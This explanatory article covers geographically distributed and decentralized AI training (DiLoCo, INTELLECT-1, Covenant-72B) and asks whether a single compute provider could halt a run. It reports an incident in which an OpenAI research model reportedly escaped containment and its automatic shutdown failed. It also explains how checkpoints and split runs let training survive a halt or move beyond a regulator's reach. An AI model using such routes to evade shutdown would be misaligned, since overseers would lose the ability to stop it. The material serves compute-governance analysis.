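# Geographically distributed and decentralized AI training, and whether one provider could isolate a run

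## What it means to isolate a training run

A training run is the whole computation that produces one AI model. For a large model, it occupies thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), for weeks or months. The chips come from providers, which can be cloud companies, smaller firms that rent out GPUs, data centers, or sometimes volunteers. Developers have usually kept all the chips of a run close together. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that proposals for governing AI often depend on this practice, because a large cluster is hard to hide. Newer training methods let groups of chips on different continents work on one model, so a single run can be split among several providers who don't know about each other. If somebody wanted to stop a particular AI system in an emergency, it would matter a great deal whether any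 one of those providers could do it.

A training run is easiest to isolate when one customer trains a model on one cluster rented from one provider. The provider knows which account holds which machines, and companies that rent out infrastructure also collect data on their clients' utilization and network traffic, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. If the provider suspends the account, the run ends.

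Isolating a training run involves three tasks. Someone has to recognize the run, which means knowing that particular machines are carrying out that computation. They then have to halt it and prevent it from being resumed on other machines from a saved copy. Suspending the customer's account only halts the run. It doesn't stop a customer who keeps a saved copy elsewhere from renting another cluster the next day and resuming training.

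Recognizing a run, halting it and keeping it from resuming can differ in difficulty even inside one company that controls everything. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about an internal research model within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a fresh run in its place. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company went back to training its most advanced systems after tightening its controls. OpenAI could keep the halted run from resuming just by deciding to, because the model was its own, but a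 provider that rents machines to a stranger can't make that decision.

### Weights, gradients and copies

How far these tasks can be separated in a larger run depends on what the chips are doing and how often they must exchange data. A language model is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the search for good values. The model takes in a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The software measures the error in these predictions, then works backward through the formula to calculate, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. These numbers, one per weight, make up the gradient. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. This cycle is one training step, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands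 of steps.

A single chip would need far too long, so developers divide the text among many. In data parallelism the system keeps several full copies of the model, known as replicas, and gives each replica its own share of the data. A replica of a big model does not fit on one chip either. In the design that Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, built at Meta, each replica takes up thousands of GPUs. At every step each replica computes a gradient from its own text, the replicas exchange their gradients, and all of them apply the same average. With K replicas, weights w, gradients g₁ to g_K and a small number η that sets the size of the adjustment, the plainest version of the rule is:

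w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

All the copies start identical and subtract the same quantity, so they stay identical. The result is the same as if one machine had read all the text at once.

Exchanging at every step takes more communication than exchanging occasionally, but it keeps the replicas from drifting apart as each trains on its own data. Combining replicas that have drifted apart can produce a worse model. Rahman compares them to two walkers descending parallel valleys with a hill between them. Each replica's loss falls as it descends, but the average of the two may lie on the hill, where the loss is higher.

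Training slows down when chips have to wait for data to be exchanged. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), processing a batch takes four seconds and exchanging data takes one more, so the chips spend a fifth of the run waiting. If the exchange took 60 seconds, as it might over the public internet, they would do useful work only 6.25 percent of the time.

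### Why a run needed one building

For a model of the size that leading developers train, even 60 seconds is far too optimistic over a home connection. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, considers a model similar to DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Each participant has an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), which is typical for consumers.

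A gradient has one number for each parameter. For DeepSeek v3's 671 billion parameters, at 32 bits per number, sending an update once up and once down takes 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits. At 60 Mb/s, that takes about 8 days. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which is roughly 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, the run would last about 5,000 years, not counting computation time. Epoch AI also calculated that if an exchange may take no more than ten minutes, the largest model the same connection can support has about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek v3's size.

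Rahman puts the standard connection inside a data center at 400 gigabits per second or more. A single link of that speed would move the same 43 trillion bits in under two minutes, and a cluster spreads the load across many links at once. A run was tied to one building because the chips had to be where these fast links were.

The 5,000-year figure is for the naive method, which nobody would use over such a line. The time depends on the size of an update, the speed of the line and the number of exchanges, and engineers can improve any of the three. Large companies have bought faster lines. Smaller groups have trained models across continents by letting each replica train alone for many steps before it synchronizes, which reduces the number of exchanges.

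### Checkpoints

Exchanging data at every step also requires all the chips to work at the same time, which helps anyone trying to halt a run. If one chip fails in an ordinary synchronous run, Salpekar and colleagues explain, every participant has to restart from the last checkpoint. Shutting down any part of such a run therefore stops all of it, at least temporarily.

Halting a training run without warning may destroy only a little work, because the run can resume from a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually together with the optimizer's state. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* explains that the system saves its progress at intervals and, after a failure, loads the saved state into a working set of GPUs. Epoch AI calculated that the best interval for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs, was about four minutes, so halting that run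 without warning would have destroyed a few minutes of work.

Restarting a run from a checkpoint does not require the original GPUs. Some systems keep their checkpoints only in the memory of neighboring chips, and those copies would be lost if the power were cut. But Epoch AI sees no substitute for checkpoints in remote storage as protection against fires, earthquakes and long power cuts, so a careful developer has an ordinary engineering reason to keep a copy off site. That copy will also survive if the provider suspends the developer's account.

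Moving a checkpoint is not hard. Epoch AI assumes three numbers of four bytes each for every parameter, which gives a checkpoint of about 8 terabytes for a model of 671 billion parameters. The 60 Mb/s connection over which training the model would take 5,000 years could transfer this file in about twelve days. A business line of 10 gigabits per second could do it in under two hours. Training repeats the transfer hundreds of thousands of times, while resuming the run elsewhere requires it only once, so a connection far too slow for training can still move a run out of reach. The new operator would also need enough chips at the destination, and for the largest models those are much harder to find than bandwidth.

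Developers also have strong commercial reasons to make runs less fragile. On about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. Their method raises that share to 80 percent by taking only the affected replica offline while the others keep training. They had broken memory chips in mind, but a provider that withdraws its machines without warning causes the same kind of gap, so the method could help a run survive that too.

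### Who could be told to stop

The largest companies already train models across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. For Llama 4, the traffic between buildings consists of exchanges between replicas, which tolerate distance better than the traffic inside a replica, and it makes up only 11.3 percent of all traffic. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's newer Muse Wonder models come from the first phase of Prometheus, a cluster in New Albany, Ohio, whose hundreds of thousands of GPUs now fill several linked buildings. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two much more distant sites, in different states, joined by dedicated fiber-optic cable so that they can work on one training job. Microsoft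 spread them out because it can no longer get enough land and electricity in one place.

None of this makes a run much harder to stop, because Meta owns the buildings, the chips and the model, and Lee and colleagues note that a problem on a single host can slow or stop an entire job. Isolating a run becomes difficult when the hardware is spread across different owners as well as different places.

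Kryś and colleagues separate the two developments. They define distributed training as training across physically distant pools of computing power with a central entity in charge, and decentralized training as training on hardware that a community contributes, without a central coordinating entity. Their grid sorts runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations:

| | One location | Many locations |
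|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralized (hypothetical) | Decentralized (Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1) |

Other writers use the terms more loosely. Epoch AI and Transformer both use "decentralized" for a single company that trains across its own data centers, so the word covers both Microsoft's private network and a network of volunteers. These have little in common when it comes to stopping a run. A distributed run has a central operator who can shut down every site with one instruction, and a government with the legal power could order the operator to do so. A fully decentralized run may have no such operator. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer networks in which the machines assign the work among themselves, new machines join without anyone's approval, and the rest reorganize when one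 drops out. They worry that such a network would have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention."

That definition describes a goal. Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol was fully decentralized as of July 2025, and INTELLECT-1, their example for that corner of the grid, had a company behind it. The definition also combines who contributes the hardware with who coordinates it, and these can vary separately. They distinguish a central server through which the copies synchronize from an organization that admits machines and gives them work, and a run may have either, both or neither. It seems better to call a run decentralized when many parties supply its hardware, and then to ask what coordinator (a server, a company, a set of rules in software), if any, it still depends on. If a run has a coordinator, there is somebody to approach, or at least something to switch off.

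The grid also leaves out the provider. One party with many locations might own them all, like Meta, rent them all from one cloud company, or rent some capacity from each of ten. Kryś and colleagues discuss the last case as "compute structuring," in which a developer splits a run among cloud providers so that no single piece attracts a regulator's attention. The developer controls the whole run and could stop it immediately, but does not want to. Each provider hosts one node, a group of closely connected chips that takes part in the run. A provider acting alone can achieve only partial isolation, in which its own node is disconnected while the others stay connected.

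*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI systems, concludes that when control is spread over several parties and none of them can secure an effective halt alone, they must coordinate. To do so, they must know they are dealing with the same run, and Rahman doubts that they can count on knowing this. A regulator who had physically located a node might still be unable to prove that it belonged to anything larger.

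## DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1: training across continents with rare synchronization

In late 2024 Prime Intellect, a start-up that pools GPUs from many data centers on one platform, trained a language model called INTELLECT-1 on machines in North America, Europe and Asia. When nodes on all three continents were training together, they exchanged data about once every 46 minutes. The run used DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind had published a year earlier. DiLoCo makes exchanges rare by letting each replica of the model train alone for hundreds of steps. It also determines what each node has to store and how much losing a node harms the run, which both matter to anyone trying to stop a run through its providers.

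### Local SGD

Researchers let replicas train alone long before large language models existed. In local SGD, each replica independently runs a number of steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain update rule given earlier. The replicas then average their weights, and each continues from the average. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to work from 2017 on training a model across mobile phones while the owners' data stayed on the phones.

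Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that on convex problems, where the loss forms a single bowl, local SGD makes as much progress per gradient as training with an exchange at every step. Over T steps, it can reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of up to √T, or up to 100 for a run of 10,000 steps.

The loss of a neural network is not a single bowl, so replicas can drift apart, and Stich's proof doesn't cover that case. In most earlier work, replicas exchanged data at least every 20 steps. Ortiz and colleagues tested local SGD on image recognition in 2021 and concluded that it had problems at scale. So it wasn't at all obvious that replicas of a language model could train alone for 500 steps and still produce a useful average.

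### How a DiLoCo round works

DiLoCo trains in rounds. At the start of a round, each of the K nodes loads the same shared weights, w_old. Each node then takes H steps alone, on its own share of the data. These inner steps use AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate how far to move that weight.

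After H steps, node number i has arrived at its own weights, wᵢ. It subtracts them from the weights it started with:

Δᵢ = w_old − wᵢ

This difference is the pseudo-gradient. Like a gradient, it has one number per weight, and subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that the training found useful. It contains the progress of H steps instead of one. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and take the average:

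Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

If the nodes simply subtracted Δ from the old weights, they would get the average of all their new weights, which is local SGD. DiLoCo treats Δ as the gradient for a second, outer optimizer called Nesterov momentum. This optimizer keeps a decaying sum v of past pseudo-gradients, so that movement builds up in directions on which successive rounds agree. In its common form, with the settings that Douillard and colleagues chose, the outer step is:

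v_new = 0.9 × v_old + Δ

w_new = w_old − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v_new)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and one node moves it to 0.90 while another moves it to 0.94. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. Local SGD would set the weight to 0.92. In DiLoCo's first round, v is also 0.08, so the weight falls by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.106, and ends at 0.894, slightly below either node's value. Douillard and colleagues found that this outer optimizer worked best of those they tried, and that plain averaging performed poorly.

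All nodes then load w_new and begin the next round. They don't exchange AdamW's running averages. Douillard and colleagues tried that, and it tripled the traffic without a significant improvement. In their experiments, an ordinary server collected the pseudo-gradients and performed the outer step, so every node in the first version of DiLoCo depended on a central machine. The formulas don't require one, since the nodes can also pass the values among themselves.

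Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) illustrates the savings with a model of 1 billion parameters. The model's gradient takes up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and sending it over a 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) connection takes 16 seconds. If the nodes send it only once every 500 steps, those 16 seconds are spread over minutes of computation.

### What the first experiments found

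Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 to 400 million parameters, small even for 2023. In the main experiment, they first trained a model of 150 million parameters in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight nodes then trained copies of it for another 64,000 steps, in 128 rounds of 500. Each node received a different kind of text, which should make the copies drift further apart. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens over which a model's prediction of the next token is spread, so lower is better.

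| Method | Training time | Computation | Exchange of data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Eight replicas, ordinary data parallelism | 1× | 8× | Every step | 15.30 |
| Eight replicas, DiLoCo | 1× | 8× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism with the same computation and 500 times fewer exchanges. The last row shows that running all the computation in sequence on one replica would produce a better model than DiLoCo, though it would take longer. Douillard and colleagues list DiLoCo's less efficient use of computation among its limitations.

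The number of inner steps, H, had little effect on the result. The team tried values from 50 to 2,000, and perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher at 1,000 steps than at 50, with a twentieth of the communication. They settled on 500. Starting DiLoCo from random weights, without the 24,000 ordinary steps, raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

Two further tests are relevant to what happens when somebody cuts nodes off. In one, the researchers randomly discarded pseudo-gradients before averaging. A node whose pseudo-gradient was discarded kept training from its own weights and tried again at the end of the next round. With half of all pseudo-gradients discarded, perplexity spiked occasionally during training but ended only 2.1 percent higher than with perfect communication.

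In the other test, the number of replicas changed during the run. One schedule went from four replicas to eight halfway through, and another went from eight to four. Two more rose gradually from one to eight or fell from eight to one. The final quality depended on the total amount of computation and hardly at all on when it was available, so the run that shrank to one replica did about as well as the one that grew to eight.

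These results suggest that a DiLoCo run can survive the withdrawal of most of its nodes, although training would progress more slowly. However, the experiments used small models, and the researchers decided in advance when each replica would leave. If a provider shuts down a server in the middle of an exchange, the training software also has to detect the loss and finish the average without that server.

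Another weakness of the original method on dispersed hardware is that the slowest node holds up the rest, because every node has to complete its H steps before averaging. Later asynchronous methods, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, relax this requirement.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one is as large as before. The connection sits idle for most of a round, then carries a number for every weight while the GPUs wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduces three changes to deal with these bursts.

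They first divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronized each fragment on its own schedule. With 100 inner steps and two fragments, for example, the nodes synchronize one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between synchronizations, but the nodes never have to send the whole model at once. For a 24-layer model, this cuts the peak bandwidth needed by a factor of eight.

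The second change lets the nodes continue training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the averaged fragment arrives, a node has already moved on by a few steps, so it blends the two versions:

w_new = α × w_local + (1 − α) × w_shared

An α of 0.5 gives the node's own recent work and the shared result equal weight. The loss rose by less than 0.2 percent when up to ten steps passed between sending an update and blending in the shared result. Delays longer than five steps saved little additional time, so the team recommends a limit of five.

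The third change cuts each value in a pseudo-gradient from 32 bits to four, with one bit for its sign and three for its rough size as a power of two. The receiving nodes add the values at full 32-bit precision so that rounding errors don't accumulate. The team found no loss of quality from this compression, whereas setting some of the values to zero clearly reduced it.

The largest comparison trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo reached the same loss as ordinary data parallelism while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction. The team estimates that on a 1 Gb/s line, the ordinary run would have taken 1,097 hours and the streaming run less than nine. Simulations for models of up to 100 billion parameters suggest that Streaming DiLoCo would need 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, while data parallelism would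 need 100 to 300 Gb/s.

But most of these experiments used only two replicas, and the figures for how busy the chips would be come from a simulator. The three changes also seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a run that used only the overlap, without the fragments, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings recommended for Streaming DiLoCo. Dividing the model into fragments therefore seems to make slightly outdated updates safe to use.

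### The cost of more replicas

In the 2023 experiments, each added replica brought its own data and computation, so adding replicas was unlikely to hurt. But going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much computation and only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. A developer deciding whether to spread a run over more sites needs a comparison that keeps the total work the same and divides it among more replicas.

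Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at Google in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They fixed the number of tokens for each model size, split each batch among up to eight replicas and synchronized every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss relative to ordinary data parallelism.

| Model size | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
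|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Splitting the work hurts larger models less, and with two replicas the largest ones did slightly better than without splitting. With four replicas, the penalty seems to have stopped shrinking somewhere above 2 billion parameters. Imperfect tuning may be the reason, because the team predicted the best settings for the 10-billion-parameter model from smaller models instead of searching for them.

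A difference of 1 or 2 percent sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that it is expensive to win back. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, in which N is the number of parameters and K the number of replicas:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × K^(0.0116)

Going from one replica to eight raises the last factor by 2.4 percent. Offsetting that would require N to be about 28 percent larger. The experiments used 20 tokens per parameter, so a larger model also trains on more text, and computation grows with the square of N. Eight replicas would therefore need about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss. Epoch AI interprets the same experiments as showing a 1.5-fold reduction in effective compute between one node and eight. If every further eightfold increase in nodes reduced it by the same factor, 10,000 nodes would need six times the computation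 of a centralized run. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and 10,000 is more than a thousand times the largest number of replicas tested.

For a run with around ten nodes, the penalty is thus well below a factor of two, which a developer who didn't want to depend on a single provider could probably accept. The connections would cost more than they do for small models, but a business could afford them. Charles and colleagues simulated a model the size of DeepSeek v3 and found that ordinary data parallelism needs 324 Gb/s between sites to keep the chips working half the time. This falls to 4.3 Gb/s with 100 inner steps and 1.7 Gb/s with 300.

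### Who supplied INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect first reproduced DiLoCo in a project called OpenDiLoCo. According to the company, that run spanned three countries on two continents and kept its chips computing 90 to 95 percent of the time. Prime Intellect then trained a model about ten times larger. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained this 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens between October 10 and November 22, 2024. The run started with four nodes and grew to as many as 14. Each node was a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's standard training chip at the time, so the run used 112 GPUs at its peak. The servers were in up to eight data centers in five countries.

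Thirty contributors provided the computing power. The model's public page, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), lists AI companies such as Hugging Face, Arcee AI and Hyperbolic, along with people identified only by screen names, such as toptickcrypto and washout_segment_0b.

Contributors to INTELLECT-1 could rent someone else's hardware. Following the instructions in Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute*, a contributor chose a server with eight H100s on the company's platform, selected the INTELLECT-1 software and started it, and the server joined the run. An option for people to connect their own machines was still "coming soon." So although INTELLECT-1 had 30 contributors, far fewer providers may have been able to switch off its machines. The owner of a data center might have known only that a customer of the platform had rented a server.

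Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to take part, but participants had to use the company's platform and software. Jaghouar and colleagues write that they added new nodes every few days. Prime Intellect could have turned a contributor away, so the run was not permissionless. Later projects gave up that control. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a run that participants could join without approval, which used heavier compression and trained a model seven times the size.

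### How nodes joined and left

All the nodes communicated over a virtual private network, which encrypts traffic and lets distant machines address each other as if they were in one building. They also reported to a master store, a small shared database that tracked which nodes were alive. Each node sent it a signal, called a heartbeat, every two seconds, and the software removed any node that missed its heartbeats for six seconds. A node that left on purpose sent a final message, which the engineers called a "deathrattle", so that the others didn't have to wait the full six seconds.

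When a node failed during an exchange, the software retried the averaging with the remaining nodes. This sometimes ran into problems because the eight GPUs in each server belonged to separate communication groups with separate stores. If a failure reached only some of the groups, processes on the same machine could have different records of which nodes were still taking part. Jaghouar and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

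Before a new node could contribute, it downloaded the current checkpoint directly from another node. The engineers had planned to let training continue during the download and have the new node skip the rest of the round, contributing a pseudo-gradient of zero to the next average. This worked, but it caused small jumps in the new node's loss. Since new nodes arrived only every few days, the team chose the safer option of pausing the whole run for the 30 to 60 minutes that a download took.

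INTELLECT-1's nodes computed the average without a central server. They formed a ring in which each node passed data to its neighbor until all of them had the result. A slow link anywhere in the ring delays every node, so a background program kept measuring the connections and looked for the ring order that made the slowest link as fast as possible. The run still had a coordinator, because the nodes needed the master store and the private network to find each other. Whoever controlled those two, presumably Prime Intellect, could have halted training everywhere without the consent of any data center.

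### How much data the nodes sent

The team chose an H of 100 as a precaution, well below the 500 of the original DiLoCo experiments. It also compressed every value in the pseudo-gradient from 32 bits to 8. For each block of values, the software divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 intervals and sent only the interval number for each value. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the nodes added the values at full precision. Exchanging values 100 times less often and at a quarter of the size reduced communication by a factor of 400.

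One hundred inner steps took 38 minutes wherever the nodes were. The time for an exchange depended on the distance:

| Location of the nodes | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Before the run, Prime Intellect expected exchanges to take less than a minute. Over the global network, the median was nearly eight minutes, and some exchanges took twice that. Jaghouar and colleagues also mention an average of about ten minutes, which would fit a long tail of slow exchanges.

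Based on these times, the run needed little bandwidth on average. With nodes on three continents, a round lasted 38 minutes plus 469 seconds, or about 46 minutes. Sending ten billion 8-bit values, or 80 billion bits, once per round requires an average of about 29 megabits per second (Mb/s). If the nodes had sent 32-bit values after every step, they would have needed to send 320 billion bits every 23 seconds, or about 14 Gb/s, nearly 500 times as much.

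Both figures ignore the overhead of the averaging protocol. In a ring of 14 nodes, each node sends almost twice the size of the pseudo-gradient, because the partial sums go around the ring once and the finished result goes around again. The traffic also came in bursts. The nodes sent each other nothing for 38 minutes, then moved the data in under eight minutes at about 170 Mb/s before overhead. Jaghouar and colleagues report connections of 500 Mb/s to 4 Gb/s between nodes, so there was some spare capacity. A household connection with an upload speed of 60 Mb/s could have carried the average load, though each exchange would have taken longer and few households have the eight H100s needed to run a node.

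Nobody trained an identical INTELLECT-1 in a single data center, so it is hard to say how much quality the model lost by training this way. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's first LLaMA also trained on about 1 trillion tokens, though on different text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for the smaller LLaMA and 46.9 percent for the larger. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored below both.

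### What one supplier held

Every node of INTELLECT-1 held a full replica of the model. Within a server, the eight GPUs divided the weights and the AdamW averages, and the server's ordinary memory held another copy of the weights along with the state of the outer optimizer. Prime Intellect had listed the need for every site to have enough memory for the entire model as a limitation of DiLoCo. This also makes a model harder to contain, because each supplier's machine held everything needed to continue training. At four bytes per number, the weights and the AdamW averages come to about 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. The replicas were identical after each exchange and then diverged for at most 100 steps. Each node also ran a small server that sent the latest checkpoint to nodes joining the run.

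Withdrawing one node cut the run's computing power by a quarter at the start and by a fourteenth when the run was at its largest. The remaining nodes removed it from the group, kept their progress since the last exchange and averaged their pseudo-gradients without it. The run lost that node's training since the last exchange, which was at most 38 minutes of work on one server. Jaghouar and colleagues show that the number of active nodes rose and fell throughout the six weeks while training stayed stable.

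INTELLECT-1's training became less stable when 4 of its 12 nodes disappeared at the same time, and the team decided to resume from a checkpoint. In the 2023 tests by Douillard and colleagues, a run had gone from eight replicas to four without lasting harm, but those models were far smaller and the change was planned. A provider that controlled several nodes of INTELLECT-1 could therefore have done more damage by withdrawing them all at once than one at a time. Even so, the run would have lost only the work since the last checkpoint and a third of its speed until replacements arrived.

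## Covenant-72B: a training run anyone could join

Prime Intellect could have turned away anyone who wanted to contribute to INTELLECT-1. The later, larger run that trained Covenant-72B had no such control. Starting in September 2025, strangers trained this 72-billion-parameter language model together over the internet. A start-up called Covenant AI wrote the software, and a blockchain called Bittensor registered and paid the participants. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, and Bittensor pays people for AI-related work in its own digital token, TAO.

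Participants could join without anyone's approval, so nobody could stop the run by withdrawing approval. But they still depended on a few shared services to find each other, exchange updates and get paid.

### Who took part

*Checkpoint One*, a post by the developers at Templar Research, announced a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens and said that anyone in the world could join. The run ended at about 1.1 trillion, according to *Covenant-72B*, the team's March 2026 technical report. The developers expected each node to have at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100s in INTELLECT-1. Participation was open in that no one checked participants' identities, but few individuals own such a machine.

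Training proceeded in rounds, as in DiLoCo, and at most 20 nodes with eight GPUs each (160 GPUs in total) could contribute to a round. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted an update each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates.

The team counted at least 70 different participants from IDs on the blockchain. It calls this a lower bound because an ID can change hands. But one person can also register several IDs, which the developers had earlier described as a known form of cheating, so there may have been fewer people. An ID identifies an account, but doesn't show who owns it, which company supplied the GPUs or which country they were in.

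The developers kept adjusting the run as it went. Fewer nodes took part than they had planned for, so around inner step 80,000 they held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to give the run time to reach its token target. When progress slowed around step 110,000, they reduced the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65. The final checkpoint is numbered 6,190, and at about 21 minutes per round, that many rounds would take three months.

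### Sending one value in 64

The pseudo-gradient of a model this size takes up 291 gigabytes at 32 bits per value, or 73 gigabytes at the 8 bits used in INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B's nodes sent about 2 gigabytes each. They used SparseLoCo, which adds much heavier compression to DiLoCo. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*.

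Each node first takes 30 inner steps with AdamW and calculates its pseudo-gradient Δᵢ as in DiLoCo. It then adds the changes that it calculated in earlier rounds but never sent, which it keeps in a buffer eᵢ:

uᵢ = Δᵢ + 0.95 × eᵢ

The node divides uᵢ into blocks of 4,096 values. In each block it keeps the 64 values that are furthest from zero, drops the rest and rounds what it kept. If Top64 stands for the selection and Q for the rounding, the node sends:

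sᵢ = Q(Top64(uᵢ))

Whatever it didn't send, including the rounding errors, goes back into the buffer for the next round:

eᵢ_new = uᵢ − sᵢ

Finally, every node averages the updates from all K contributors and applies the result to the shared weights, where α is the size of the outer step:

w_new = w_old − α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The buffer is called error feedback, and it makes such heavy compression possible. Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.01 in every round, and a value has to exceed 0.05 to be among the 64 largest in its block. The node sends nothing for this weight in the first round, but the weight's total in the buffer grows to 0.0195 in the second round, 0.0285 in the third and 0.053 in the sixth, when the node sends it. A steady change can grow to as much as 20 times its original size in the buffer. If a weight moves up in one round and down in the next, its changes mostly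 cancel and the node rarely sends them.

To round the selected values, the software divides their range within each group of weights into four intervals and replaces each value with the average of its interval. Two bits are enough to identify the interval. In a model with 512 million parameters, Sarfi and colleagues found the same loss with 2 bits as with 32, but with 1 bit the loss rose from 2.70 to 4.79.

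The node also has to say where in the block each value belongs. There are 4,096 possible positions, or 2¹², so a position takes 12 bits. The compression follows from these numbers:

Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Most of the message therefore consists of positions. In theory, 7.36 bits per position would be enough, which would shrink the message by a third, but the engineers found that getting close to this limit took too much processing. Since the nodes exchange updates only once every 30 steps, each one sends about 4,400 times less than if it sent a full 32-bit gradient after every step. For INTELLECT-1, the reduction was 400 times.

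SparseLoCo also drops DiLoCo's outer momentum, the running sum of past pseudo-gradients. Sarfi and colleagues found that simply combining momentum with the selection of the largest values worked badly. They suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large values that get through, until these dominate the updates. They argue that the error-feedback buffer can replace momentum because it also accumulates past changes.

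They also report that SparseLoCo reaches a lower loss than DiLoCo with far less communication. That is true of their best settings, but it depends on how many values the nodes send. The table gives the final loss of the 512-million-parameter model when SparseLoCo sends one value in 64, as Covenant-72B did:

| Inner steps | Nodes | Exchange at every step | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
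| 15 | 8 | 2.69 | 2.76 | 2.74 |
| 15 | 16 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 50 | 8 | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.89 |
| 50 | 16 | 2.69 | 2.87 | 2.92 |

With 50 inner steps, SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo only when it sent a larger share of the values, such as one in eight. Covenant-72B used 30 inner steps, which is between the two cases in the table, and was more than 100 times larger than the test model. It's hard to tell from these experiments whether compression reduced the model's quality.

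### How Gauntlet chose the contributors

A run that accepts anyone has to deal with participants who send useless updates or copy someone else's, especially when it pays them. Covenant AI handles this with a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how Gauntlet worked in an earlier run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They believe this was the first language model pre-training run with fully open participation.

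Gauntlet relies on a validator, a computer that holds its own copy of the model and tests the updates on it. The main test measures whether an update makes the model better. If L is the loss on a small random sample of text and b is a small step size, the score of node i's update is:

LossScore = L(w) − L(w − b × sᵢ)

A positive score means the loss fell. A node's score varies a lot from round to round, even when the node does nothing differently, and testing every update would take too long. The validator in the earlier run therefore tested only five nodes per round and ranked them against each other. It then updated a long-term rating for each node with OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. In simulations, a node that trained on twice as much text soon had a clearly higher rating.

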